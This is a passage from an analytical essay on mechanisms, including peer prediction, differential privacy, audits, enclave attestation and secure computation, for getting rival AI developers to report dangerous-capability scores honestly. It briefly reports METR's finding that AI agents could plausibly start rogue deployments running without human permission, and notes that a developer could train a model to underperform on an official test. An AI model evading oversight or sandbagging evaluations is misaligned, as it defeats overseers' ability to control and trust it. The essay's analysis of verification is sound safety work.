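Accurate tests help in both columns because the other two developers usually agree, so a lie rarely changes the verdict and usually puts the liar in the minority. With inaccurate tests, a liar is almost as likely as an honest developer to match the majority, so the reward does little to encourage honesty.

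This works with only three participants because their information overlaps. Kearns and colleagues need a large game for their general mediators. McLean and Postlewaite instead need each participant's information to be nearly redundant, which they point out can be achieved by adding participants or by giving a few participants much the same information.

Developers' results move together on some questions about AI, such as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure or whether a widely used safeguard fails. But if only one developer has crossed the danger line, the others' evaluations can't replace its own, so that developer is informationally large just when the others most need its report.

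### Three participants and unknown odds

The original form of peer prediction requires the mediator to know the odds, such as the 0.8 and 0.3 in the example. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) avoids this by asking participants for both their own answer and a forecast of everyone's answers. It rewards answers that are more common than participants collectively predicted, but it can fail in small groups. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people in which an honest answer scores −0.45 on average and a lie scores about 0.30.

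Their own method works for any group of three or more. To score D, the mediator proceeds as follows:

1. D, E and F each report "high" or "low" and forecast the share of high results.
2. The mediator takes E's forecast, y. It raises y if D reported "high" and lowers it if D reported "low," by y or 1 − y, whichever is smaller.
3. It scores this adjusted forecast against F's report with the quadratic rule.
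4. It also scores D's own forecast against F's report, which gives D a reason to forecast honestly.

Suppose D is high. If E is also high, E forecasts 0.8, but D's result raises F's true chance to 0.9. Reporting "high" moves the forecast to 1, which is closer to 0.9 than the 0.6 that D would get by reporting "low." If E is low, it forecasts 0.3, and F's true chance is 0.4. Reporting "high" then moves the forecast to 0.6, which is closer to 0.4 than the 0 that D would get by reporting "low."

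D's average score under the adjusted forecast is 0.864 if D is honest and 0.776 if D lies. Because the difference is only 0.088, the score must be multiplied by about $2.3 billion to offset a $200 million gain from lying, compared with $800 million if the mediator knows the odds.

Witkowski and Parkes still assume that the participants agree on the odds, which may be unrealistic for AI developers with different private tests. In a separate paper, they drop this assumption by asking participants for forecasts before and after they learn their results. A mediator could ask developers to submit a forecast before they run an agreed test, but would have to trust that they hadn't already run it.

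The method in the 2014 paper handles only yes-or-no answers. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* extends it to questions with more than two possible answers and still works for small groups, so a mediator could ask which of several danger levels a model had reached.

### When everyone tells the same lie

All these methods reward a developer for agreeing with other developers' reports. McLean and Postlewaite note that their oil-prospecting example has another equilibrium, in which every prospector reports little oil whatever their tests show.

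The same problem appears in the table of payments for D. If all six developers always report "low," each receives $72 million and none has to strengthen its safeguards. A developer that alone truthfully reported "high" would pay $368 million. Honest reporting earns nothing on average, so the six would do better by lying together, at the mediator's expense. If the developers funded the payments themselves, they couldn't profit from the mediator, but none would have a reason to be the first to tell the truth.

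The six developers could all deliberately understate their results without a secret agreement, as long as each expected the others to do the same. To make this less attractive, the mediator would need some evidence that the developers don't control.

### Combining payments with privacy

In *Truthful Linear Regression*, Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett combine peer prediction with joint differential privacy. An analyst wants to estimate how people's private answers depend on facts about them that the analyst can check, such as age. People can lie about their answers, and they dislike losing privacy.

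The analyst randomly divides the people into two groups, estimates the relationship in each group and adds noise to both estimates. Each person's payment depends on how well their answer fits the estimate from the other group. Joint differential privacy allows this because nobody else sees the payment.

Correlation doesn't affect the formal privacy guarantee here either, because Cummings and colleagues use their assumptions about how the data arise only to prove that people report honestly and that the estimate is accurate.

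Ordinary linear regression won't work with this kind of noise because one person's data can change the result by any amount. The analyst therefore uses ridge regression, which limits each person's effect by pulling the estimate towards zero. This biases the estimate, so honesty is only approximately the best choice, but the bias shrinks as the group grows. In one version of the main result, the share of people who might still lie, the squared error of the estimate and the total payments all shrink in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of people. Ignoring constants, this is 0.03 for a million people and 0.64 for six.

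Total payments can shrink because people in this model lie mainly to protect their privacy, and that motive weakens as ε falls. AI developers would also lie to influence their rivals, and that motive stays strong when there are only six developers.

With six developers, a mediator could use a simpler combination. It publishes the count of "high" reports with Laplace noise of scale 2, so ε = 0.5. To pay D, it subtracts D's report from the published count and divides by five, which gives a noisy average of the others' reports. It then uses this average in the quadratic score in place of the peer's chance of being high. Because the noise is zero on average and the payment is linear in the others' average, a lie still lowers D's expected payment by 0.25b. By the billboard lemma, the whole scheme satisfies joint differential privacy.

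As with the alarm, the noise limits the average gain from a $200 million lie to $49 million, so b can fall from $800 million to $196 million. But the noise also adds random variation, with a standard deviation of about $67 million, to the payment for a report of "high," and the count is still a poor alarm for a single dangerous model.

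## Can checking the reports replace large numbers?

All six developers could tell the same lie undetected because the mediator could only compare their reports with one another. If the mediator can also check the reports against evidence that the developers don't control, lying can become worse for a developer than reporting honestly, even in a group of six. But checking doesn't hide a developer's result from its rivals the way adding noise can in a large group.

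### What verified reports solve

If the mediator can verify every score and all six developers must take part, it doesn't need noise to discourage lies. It can compute an exact correlated equilibrium from the true scores, so no developer gains by disobeying the advice and the slack is zero. An alarm for the first dangerous model can be right every time, instead of at most 62% of the time at ε = 0.5.

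The strong mediator of Kearns and colleagues can also verify reports, but it still needs privacy and a large game because its players may stay away. In a group of six, staying away can have the same effect as lying. In the example, three developers are over the line. If the mediator ignores missing reports, C can stay away and lower the count from three to two, just as it could by reporting 0.69 instead of 0.71. If the mediator counts every missing report as dangerous, C gains nothing by staying away, but D can stay away and raise the count to four, just as it could by reporting 0.75. The mediator could send its warnings only to developers that take part, but this wouldn't deter D, which plans to release whatever it hears.

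Developers can also choose which genuine results to submit. Suppose C's model scores 0.71 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs of the test. A single run falls below the danger line of 0.7 about 37% of the time. If C runs the test five times and submits the lowest score, that score falls below the line 90% of the time. A mediator that checks the submitted run will find nothing wrong with it. To prevent this, the mediator would have to know about every run, or decide which run counts before anyone sees a score.

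Finally, verifying the reports doesn't oblige developers to follow the mediator's advice. A mediator that can't enforce its advice can only recommend what developers already have reason to do, which may be unsafe. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, A cuts its precautions when it learns that B is close behind. A is more likely to do so if it knows that B's score is genuine.

### How large must the penalty be?

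Checking every result would be expensive, so a mediator might check only some and punish the lies it finds. Let G be what a developer gains from a lie, p the chance that the mediator detects the lie, and F the penalty. A liar gains G and expects to lose p × F, so lying doesn't pay if

p × F > G

In the six-developer example, G is $200 million. If the mediator audits two developers each round, and an audit exposes a false report 60% of the time, p is 1/3 × 0.6, or 20%. F must then be more than $1 billion, the whole difference between a developer's best and worst outcomes.

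Noise lowers the penalty required. At ε = 0.5, the best possible alarm limits D's average gain from lying to $49 million:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed with an exact alarm | Penalty needed with the best alarm at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 billion | $980 million |
| 20% | $1 billion | $245 million |
| 50% | $400 million | $98 million |
| 90% | $222 million | $54 million |

However, the noisy alarm is still right only 62% of the time. Better audits also lower the penalty, but they don't change the alarm's accuracy.

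The size of the penalty needed also depends on when the audit finishes. If it finishes before rivals act on the report, D gets its $200 million only in the 80% of cases in which the mediator misses the lie, so the penalty has to exceed (0.8 × $200 million)/0.2, or $800 million. But an audit that takes three months would expose most lies only after a rival had delayed its launch.

A developer may not know the full capability of its own model, so an honest report can look false when an auditor obtains a higher score. If auditors wrongly penalise an honest developer with probability w, the developer loses w × F on average, and the condition becomes (p − w) × F > G. With w at 5%, F must exceed $1.33 billion, and an honest developer would lose an average of at least $67 million per round. Few companies would join on those terms, so a mediator would probably have to reserve large penalties for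 clear evidence of deceit, such as altered records, and that would again lower the chance of detection.

### What fines does the law allow?

The American laws that deal most directly with frontier AI set much lower limits:

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it can deter at a 20% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $200,000, then $600,000 |
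| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $240 million for a company with a turnover of $40 billion |

California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Even if detection were certain, the law's fine could not deter a developer that stood to gain more than $1 million from a single false statement.

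The European limit is high enough for the largest companies. It is 3% of the previous year's turnover, which comes to $1 billion for a company that earned $33 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $400 billion, so its limit is around $12 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic both earned well under $33 billion in 2025, but at its latest quarterly rate OpenAI earns $40 billion a year, and 3% of that is $1.2 billion. A regulator may impose much less than the limit. The fine applies to misleading information that a company gives the European Commission in response to a request, so a false report to a private mediator wouldn't automatically count.

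Developers could agree on their own penalties, for example by each depositing $1 billion with the mediator. But American courts often refuse to enforce an agreed penalty that is far larger than the harm it is meant to cover. That could be a problem here, because the penalty has to make up for the lies that nobody detects. A developer caught lying might also lose customers, and the other developers might expel it from the exchange.

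### Punishing lies without finding them

Nissim and colleagues propose a way to punish lies without having to detect them. As in their retraining example, an organiser usually runs a differentially private procedure, but occasionally runs another that requires everyone to act as if their report were true.

The private procedure gives each outcome a score V between 0 and 1, based on the reports. V might be the participants' average payoff. With n participants, the organiser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(nεV/(2d)), where d/n is the most that one report can change V. Outcomes with higher scores are more likely, but changing one report multiplies any outcome's probability by at most e^ε. For ε below 1, a participant therefore gains less than 2ε by lying.

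The occasional procedure ignores the reports when it picks an outcome, then forces each participant to do whatever would be best if its report were true. For every possible lie, at least one outcome must make this forced action a bad one. Let r be the lowest probability with which the procedure picks such an outcome, and γ the least that a liar then loses. If the organiser uses this procedure with probability q, honesty is strictly best when

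q × r × γ ≥ 2ε

The left side is the smallest average loss from lying and the right side is more than the largest possible gain.

Suppose developer D has a score of 0.55 but reports 0.75, and the occasional procedure always makes developers over the line wait. If waiting costs D $400 million on a stake of $1 billion, r is 1 and γ is 0.4. At ε = 0.5, q would have to be 2.5, but a probability can't exceed 1. If q is 10%, ε can be at most 0.02, and the noise on the average of six scores then has a scale of 8.3. The tighter limit on how far one report can change a probability would allow an ε of about 0.09, but the noise would still have a scale of 1.9, three times the true average.

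Nissim and colleagues' condition for honesty doesn't depend on the number of participants, n, but their proof that the outcome will be close to the best one does. It requires n/ln n to exceed 8d/(rγ). For an average payoff, d is 1, so with D's figures this takes about 90 participants. Even if every liar were certain to lose everything, n/ln n would have to exceed 8, which takes about 27 participants. For six developers, it is only 3.3.

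The punishment also works in only one direction. If C reports 0.69 instead of 0.71, the occasional procedure treats its model as safe and lets C release it, which is what C wanted. Nissim and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that any two types would sometimes want to act differently. To satisfy this assumption, the mediator could require developers that report low scores to accept a condition that only those with dangerous models would mind, such as unlimited liability for any attack their models later made possible.

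Confidentiality is another problem. The mechanism discloses everyone's reports when participants' best actions depend on one another's information, as they do for rival developers, so that participants can decide how to act. The organiser can keep the reports secret only when each participant can choose well using its own information alone.

### Rivals as testers

Competitors have the skill to check one another and a motive to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results that August. The tests mainly covered behaviour, such as flattery, resistance to jailbreaks and willingness to help with misuse, so they didn't establish whether either company had reported its dangerous-capability scores correctly.

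The two companies later came close to a formal agreement on such tests, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that article, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company access to models that the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones. Both companies promised not to keep the other's data.

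A rival can repeat a developer's test once the model is on sale. That is too late to verify a warning about an unreleased model, but it could still expose an old lie. For a fair comparison, the rival would need a version without the usual safeguards. Otherwise, a model that refuses to help with an attack looks the same as one that is unable to help.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests some plausible obstacles. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. A written warning from a rival would also increase a company's liability if it released the model anyway. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said this liability "would be enormous."

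That liability adds to the penalty F, so it would help to deter lies, but it could also discourage companies from taking part. Ehsan argues that companies that join voluntarily create a record that could be used against them, and that a rule for all companies would remove this disadvantage relative to those that stay out. He also warns that two dominant companies might certify each other without making their models much safer.

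### Evaluators with inside access

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has come closest to acting as a mediator between rivals. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and other confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four, much as a mediator might combine private messages with a public billboard. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments," in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them highly resistant to countermeasures.

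The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own confidential information. Until they had approved what METR could disclose, they could also leave the project without METR telling anyone. This probably made them easier to recruit. But a company that expected a bad result could have left quietly, and readers would have had no reason to suspect one because they wouldn't have known the company had taken part.

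METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the project's design and some of its judgements. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see this information and publish evidence and conclusions. The team's six members work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions,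 according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive details.

METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assesses the August risk report's section on the danger that AI might automate AI research. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

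Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research greatly, but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." The public statement may well have been true, but it left out how close the figure was to 2, and an evaluator that had seen only the public version could not have pointed this out.

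Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. A rival reading the report would therefore get METR's verdict and a rough idea of what was missing.

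An unfavourable review can also lead a company to correct its claims. After its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version and updated its own review to match. But the reviews carry no fine, so F in the audit condition consists mainly of embarrassment and its consequences.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally,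 but they don't rule out friendships. For a mediator, the power to revoke access is the more serious weakness, because a company can end the checks, and so lower p, just when it has most to hide.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication, and a delay of even a few weeks could make a finding useless as a warning.

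METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to compare their results without showing either company the other's data. For now, each company negotiates its own terms and controls its own redactions, and neither has committed to act on what METR finds at the other.

### The auditors promised for 31 December

More companies will soon have outside auditors. In early December, the six signatories of the White House's September accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

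The accord is nonbinding, as Semafor notes in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan adds that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. None of the five dated commitments mentions sharing an auditor's findings with the other companies or penalizing a company that misleads its auditor. If the six companies later agreed to exchange reports, the accord would make those reports easier to verify, but the auditors might use different methods, and each would work for the company it was checking.

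### Proving that a test took place

Cryptography and special hardware could confirm the basic facts of a test without giving an auditor a copy of the model. One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the owner of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read or alter:

1. Before the test, the developer sends the mediator a hash of the model's weights. This is a short code that would change if any weight changed, but it doesn't reveal the weights.
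2. The mediator and the developer agree on a test program, including its prompts, tools and computing budget, and record its hash too.
3. The developer loads the model and the program into the enclave, which runs the test and signs a record of the score and both hashes.
4. The mediator checks the signature using a public key from the chip maker. When the developer releases the model, the mediator can check that its weights have the same hash.

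Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this kind for *Attestable Audits* (2025) and used it to run benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. Such a system would stop D from inventing a score of 0.75. It would also solve part of the elicitation problem, because all six developers could run the same program with the same computing budget.

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. The developer proves mathematically that a model with the stated hash produced the stated answers, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The main obstacle is the computing required. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, and a long task takes many passes. Astra worked for 29 hours to break into a browser.

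Enclaves are faster, but the developer usually owns the machine and can tamper with it. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from processors that run enclaves. It requires physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000. A developer that extracted a signing key could forge a test record. The mediator could avoid this by running the tests in a data centre that the developer doesn't control, but the developer would then have to send its most valuable model there. Before relying on the signatures, rivals might also want to know whether the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found affect those signatures.

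Neither method tells the mediator about tests that a developer ran elsewhere. C could try the agreed program on its own computers first, then make small changes to the model until it would score 0.69 on the official run. It could also train the model to do badly on that program. An enclave would accurately record the low score. The mediator could make this harder by keeping some test questions secret until the official run and asking for the model's hash before revealing them.

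Some of the most informative tests are hard to standardise. In Astra's expert-led trial, for example, people had to notice that the target lacked some of its normal defences. An enclave could sign a log of what the model did in such a trial, but an expert would still have to interpret it.

### Are safety claims precise enough to verify?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught their models to do well on them. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks that outside evaluators should spend less effort checking claims and more producing new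 evidence, as scientists do.

This objection applies less to the score on a particular test. ExploitBench has a fixed set of flaws and milestones, so an auditor can repeat the test and compare the results. Auditors can also check how many times a developer ran a test and which version of the model it used. These checks wouldn't require agreement about the overall risk, and they would make it harder to hide unfavourable runs.

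But the mediator's alarm depends on whether a model is over a danger line, and judging that usually takes more than one score, as it did for Astra. If auditors can't agree on whether a model is dangerous, they are less likely to detect a false report and more likely to punish an honest developer. The penalty needed to deter lies then grows quickly. With a 20% chance of detecting a lie and a 15% chance of punishing an honest developer, it would be $4 billion.

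METR's review of Anthropic partly answers Cotra. The threshold was imprecise, and METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, but the evaluators could still show that the public wording hid an important uncertainty. An auditor can show that without proving that a company lied. Such a finding helps rivals decide how much to rely on a report, but it would be a poor basis for a $1 billion penalty.

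Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy one another's safety methods, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators did good work. She says companies have tried exchanging evidence privately and found it very difficult, because sharing details with a competitor is hard socially and legally. She thinks competitors now learn about one another's work mainly from public documents.

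Publication would help most with safeguards and test methods, because a company loses relatively little if others copy them. It is less likely to work for the capabilities of unreleased models, because a company's scores are valuable to its competitors. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence for fear of helping other developers.

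## How have other small groups of rivals pooled secrets, and could AI developers do the same?

Companies in other industries hold figures that would be useful to combine but risky to show a competitor, such as a bank's exposure to bad loans or a firm's losses from hacking. Researchers and statistics offices have found ways to compute a combined figure while keeping each company's figure secret. Some of the groups of companies involved had only six members, so their experience is closer to the AI developers' position than a theorem about a million players.

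### Adding up scores that nobody shows

Secure multiparty computation is cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, give a simple method for sums. Suppose developers A, B and C from the six-developer example want to know their average score:

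1. Each developer privately sends each of the others a random number between 0 and 3.
2. Each takes its own score, adds the random numbers it received and subtracts the ones it sent. It then adds or subtracts 3 until the result lies between 0 and 3, and publishes it.
3. Everyone adds up the three published figures and brings the total into the same range.

With one set of random numbers, the calculation looks like this:

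| Developer | Score | Random numbers received | Random numbers sent | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 1.1 + 0.3 | 1.4 + 2.1 | 1.72 |
| B | 0.74 | 1.4 + 2.9 | 1.1 + 2.3 | 1.64 |
| C | 0.71 | 2.1 + 2.3 | 0.3 + 2.9 | 1.91 |

The published figures add up to 5.27. Subtracting 3 leaves the true total, 2.27, so the average is 0.76. The random numbers cancel because each one is subtracted by one developer and added by another.

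B's published figure depends partly on the numbers that B and C sent each other, which A never sees. The difference between those two numbers is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so B's 1.64 fits every possible score equally well. Abbe and colleagues prove that the method reveals only the total if everyone follows the steps.

The total itself can reveal a lot. A can subtract its own 0.82 and learn that B and C scored 1.45 between them, so neither can have scored below 0.45. If A and B share their scores with each other, they can work out that C scored exactly 0.71. In a group of six, any five members can work out the sixth's score in the same way. Joint differential privacy would let those five learn very little about the sixth, but it would make the answer noisy. If a new member joins after the first round and the others' scores haven't changed, its score is also revealed, because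 it is the difference between the two totals.

The method also doesn't ensure that the inputs are true. If C enters 0.69 instead of 0.71, the arithmetic still works. A developer that publishes last could work out the true total privately, then change its own figure so that everyone else gets a false total. The developers could prevent this by each locking in a figure cryptographically before anyone reveals theirs. More elaborate protocols keep the inputs secret even from coalitions that break the rules, according to *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026). But no protocol can verify that a score came from a real test.

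In principle, secure computation works for any calculation, though complicated ones can be slow. Six developers could therefore run the mediator's whole algorithm this way, including the noise, and each receive only its own advice. There would be no central database from which an employee or intruder could leak the scores. But the limits on accuracy, such as the alarm's 62% at ε = 0.5, would stay the same, because they depend only on what the algorithm sends out.

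### Banks' risk exposures

Abbe and colleagues designed their method for financial regulation. Before the crisis of 2007–2009, even AIG and Lehman Brothers had no duty to tell any regulator about their leverage or their exposure to other firms. Banks treat such figures as trade secrets. A secure sum would let regulators and the public see the risk in the whole system without seeing any one bank's position.

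Abbe and colleagues demonstrate their method by computing the total property loans of three banks, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, for each quarter from 1986 to 2010. The figures were already public, so the banks took no part. The method needs only two rounds of messages, and Abbe and colleagues say it would be extremely fast even for several thousand participants.

By running the method twice, banks could compute the size of a market and then the sum of their squared market shares, a standard index of concentration. Developers could likewise use two sums to compute the average of their scores and how widely the scores vary. If one developer scores 0.9 and the other five score 0.2, the average is an unremarkable 0.32, but the standard deviation of 0.26 shows that the scores are far from uniform.

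Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that the cryptography doesn't guarantee truthful inputs. They would rely on random inspections and severe penalties, which regulators already use. They also think that privacy removes the main motive for dishonesty, because a bank has no need to hide a figure that nobody else will see.

This argument is convincing for banks that would lie only out of fear of exposure, but weaker for banks that want to influence the others. Abbe and colleagues hope that banks will become more cautious when they see total leverage rising. If so, a bank could exaggerate its own leverage to make its rivals lend less, and the total would rise by the full amount of the exaggeration. Developer D has the same reason to report 0.75 instead of 0.55.

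Their example of voluntary sharing is Markit, a company that in 2001 began pooling banks' confidential prices for credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default. Thirteen banks contributed data in its early years. Markit removed the banks' names and released the same data to all its customers at the same time. The banks had to trust Markit with their individual prices, but each had a use for an accurate result because it needed reliable prices to value its own holdings.

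### Companies' losses from cyberattacks

MIT researchers built a system called SCRAM to pool companies' experience of cyberattacks (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020, *SCRAM: A Platform for Securely Measuring Cyber Risk*). Each company encrypts a list of its defences, its losses and the failures that led to them. A central server adds up the encrypted figures without being able to read them. It returns an encrypted answer, which nobody can read until every participant has applied its own secret key, as the researchers explain in Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*.

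The first group was about the size of the Frontier Model Forum. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues report six firms in *Mind the Gap*, while MIT News reports seven, with an average of 50,000 employees each, in *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. The firms pooled data on about 50 incidents. The three costliest kinds of failure, each causing more than $1 million in losses, involved malware, communication over unauthorised network ports and the management of security logs.

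Every firm said it blocked unauthorised ports, yet attackers had used such ports in many of the expensive incidents. The firms may have described their policies honestly without knowing how well those policies worked. An AI developer could be wrong about its own safeguards in the same way, and a secure computation would add up the mistaken answers without anyone noticing.

Mistakes in the data are hard to find for the same reason. According to *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), one firm in the first round formatted its data wrongly, which harmed the analysis. The system could only count and add, and staff had to enter the data by hand on computers cut off from the internet.

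Reynolds and colleagues later used SCRAM with 25 firms that were in the same industry and had combined revenue of $23 billion. Each firm rated how fully it had adopted 22 defences and reported its incidents over two and a half years. The computation produced 161 figures, including the number of incidents, the total cost and the cost attributable to each failed defence. Each firm could then privately compare itself with the average.

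Readers can infer a good deal about individual incidents from some of those published figures. SCRAM divides the cost of each incident equally among the defences that failed. Two backup failures account for $75,000 each, a login security failure for $15,000, and poor staff training for $90,000, which is exactly $75,000 plus $15,000. One plausible reading is that training failed in two separate incidents, one costing $75,000 per failed defence and the other $15,000. If so, a firm that had suffered one of them could recognise its own figure, subtract it from the training total and learn about the other incident.

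*Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty's 2024 master's thesis at MIT, shows this kind of leak systematically. Magrefty uses linear programming, which searches for values that satisfy a set of equations and limits, to demonstrate that SCRAM's totals reveal sensitive facts about individual participants. He also finds that existing privacy methods work badly on such small groups, and proposes two new ones. One clusters similar values and publishes a summary of each cluster. The other turns numbers into yes-or-no questions and has participants give some wrong answers at random.

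Random answers are a form of local differential privacy, which gives inaccurate counts in a small group. Suppose each of the six developers says whether it is over the danger line, telling the truth 62% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 0.5. An analyst can correct for the known rate of false answers, but the estimated count still has a standard deviation of 4.8 developers. If a trusted mediator instead adds Laplace noise to the true count, the standard deviation is 2.8.

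SCRAM has no audits or penalties. The researchers help firms fill in the forms correctly, and software checks each file before upload, but firms report their own losses and ratings. The 25 firms had expected the group's losses to be much larger than those reported. Several suggested that only well-protected firms had volunteered, which is plausible, but under-reporting would also make the losses look small.

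These firms can be expected to report honestly mainly because they have little to gain from lying. A firm that exaggerates its losses doesn't make a competitor delay a product. The researchers had more trouble getting firms to participate, and many of the companies they approached wanted to see the first results before contributing anything. MIT News reported that the researchers hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, enough to estimate the financial cost when particular defences fail. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) describes a later SCRAM survey of American municipalities with 84 respondents. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than that.

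### When a statistics office must withhold a total

Government statisticians have long dealt with industries dominated by a few companies. The US Census Bureau, for example, collects confidential sales figures from businesses and publishes totals by industry and region. If a region has only two or three large firms, each could use the total to estimate a competitor's sales. The bureau uses the p% rule to decide when to withhold a total.

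Suppose six firms report 40, 5, 2, 1, 0 and 0 security incidents, and the office considers publishing the total of 48. Each firm can subtract its own count to find the highest number that the largest firm could have reported:

| Who is estimating | Highest possible count for the largest firm | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm with 5 incidents | 48 − 5 = 43 | 7.5% |
| The firm with 2 | 48 − 2 = 46 | 15% |
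| The firm with 1 | 48 − 1 = 47 | 17.5% |
| A firm with none, or an outsider | 48 | 20% |

The second-largest firm always gets the closest estimate. Its error is the sum of all the counts except the two largest, which here is 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3. If T is the total, x₁ the largest count and x₂ the second largest, the office must withhold the total when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

At p = 10, the right-hand side is 4, which is more than 3, so the office must withhold the total. At p = 5, it is 2, so the office could publish. Offices often keep p secret so that firms can't work backwards from it.

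Withholding one number may not be enough. If the office publishes a national total of 100 and a figure of 52 for the only other region, anyone can subtract to get the withheld 48. The office therefore has to withhold a second figure.

The six developers' scores easily pass the rule. They add up to 3.52, and the four lowest make up 1.96 of that, far more than 10% of A's 0.82. But the rule assumes B knows nothing about the other four scores beforehand. A stricter version, the pq rule, assumes each participant can already estimate the others' figures to within q percent. If system cards and public benchmarks let B estimate the four lowest scores to within 4%, B could calculate A's score to within 10%, and the office would have to withhold the total.

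A count of dangerous models causes a different problem. Each developer with a dangerous model contributes 1 and the others contribute 0. The rule lets the office publish a count of zero, or any count from three to six. The office must withhold a count of one or two, because everything except the two largest contributions is then zero. Developers that knew the rule could therefore infer from a missing count that there were one or two dangerous models.

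Governments keep answers to official surveys honest mainly by law. American companies must answer the economic census, and a wilfully false answer carries a fine of up to $10,000. Such a small fine can work for a census because a company gains so little by misleading one, but it wouldn't deter a lie worth $200 million. The law also forbids the Census Bureau to use a company's answers for anything except statistics, so an honest answer can't lead to a tax bill or a prosecution. AI developers have no such assurance when they report a dangerous capability.

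### What six developers could compute

Developers could combine secure computation with the test records described earlier. A protected processor signs each record to show which model and program produced the score. The computation would accept only signed scores from the agreed test, and would output only whether any developer had exceeded the threshold. This would rule out invented scores without adding noise, and no central party would hold the six companies' results.

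C could still weaken its model before the official test. With an exact alarm, the five innocent developers would each know that one of the others was over the threshold. If people already regard two companies as the leaders, they would immediately suspect those two.

SCRAM requires every participant's key to unlock an answer, which would give each developer a veto. A developer that expected a bad result could refuse to use its key, although refusing would look suspicious. The group could instead let any four of the six keys unlock an answer. No single developer could then block a result, but any four acting together could also unlock the other two companies' scores.

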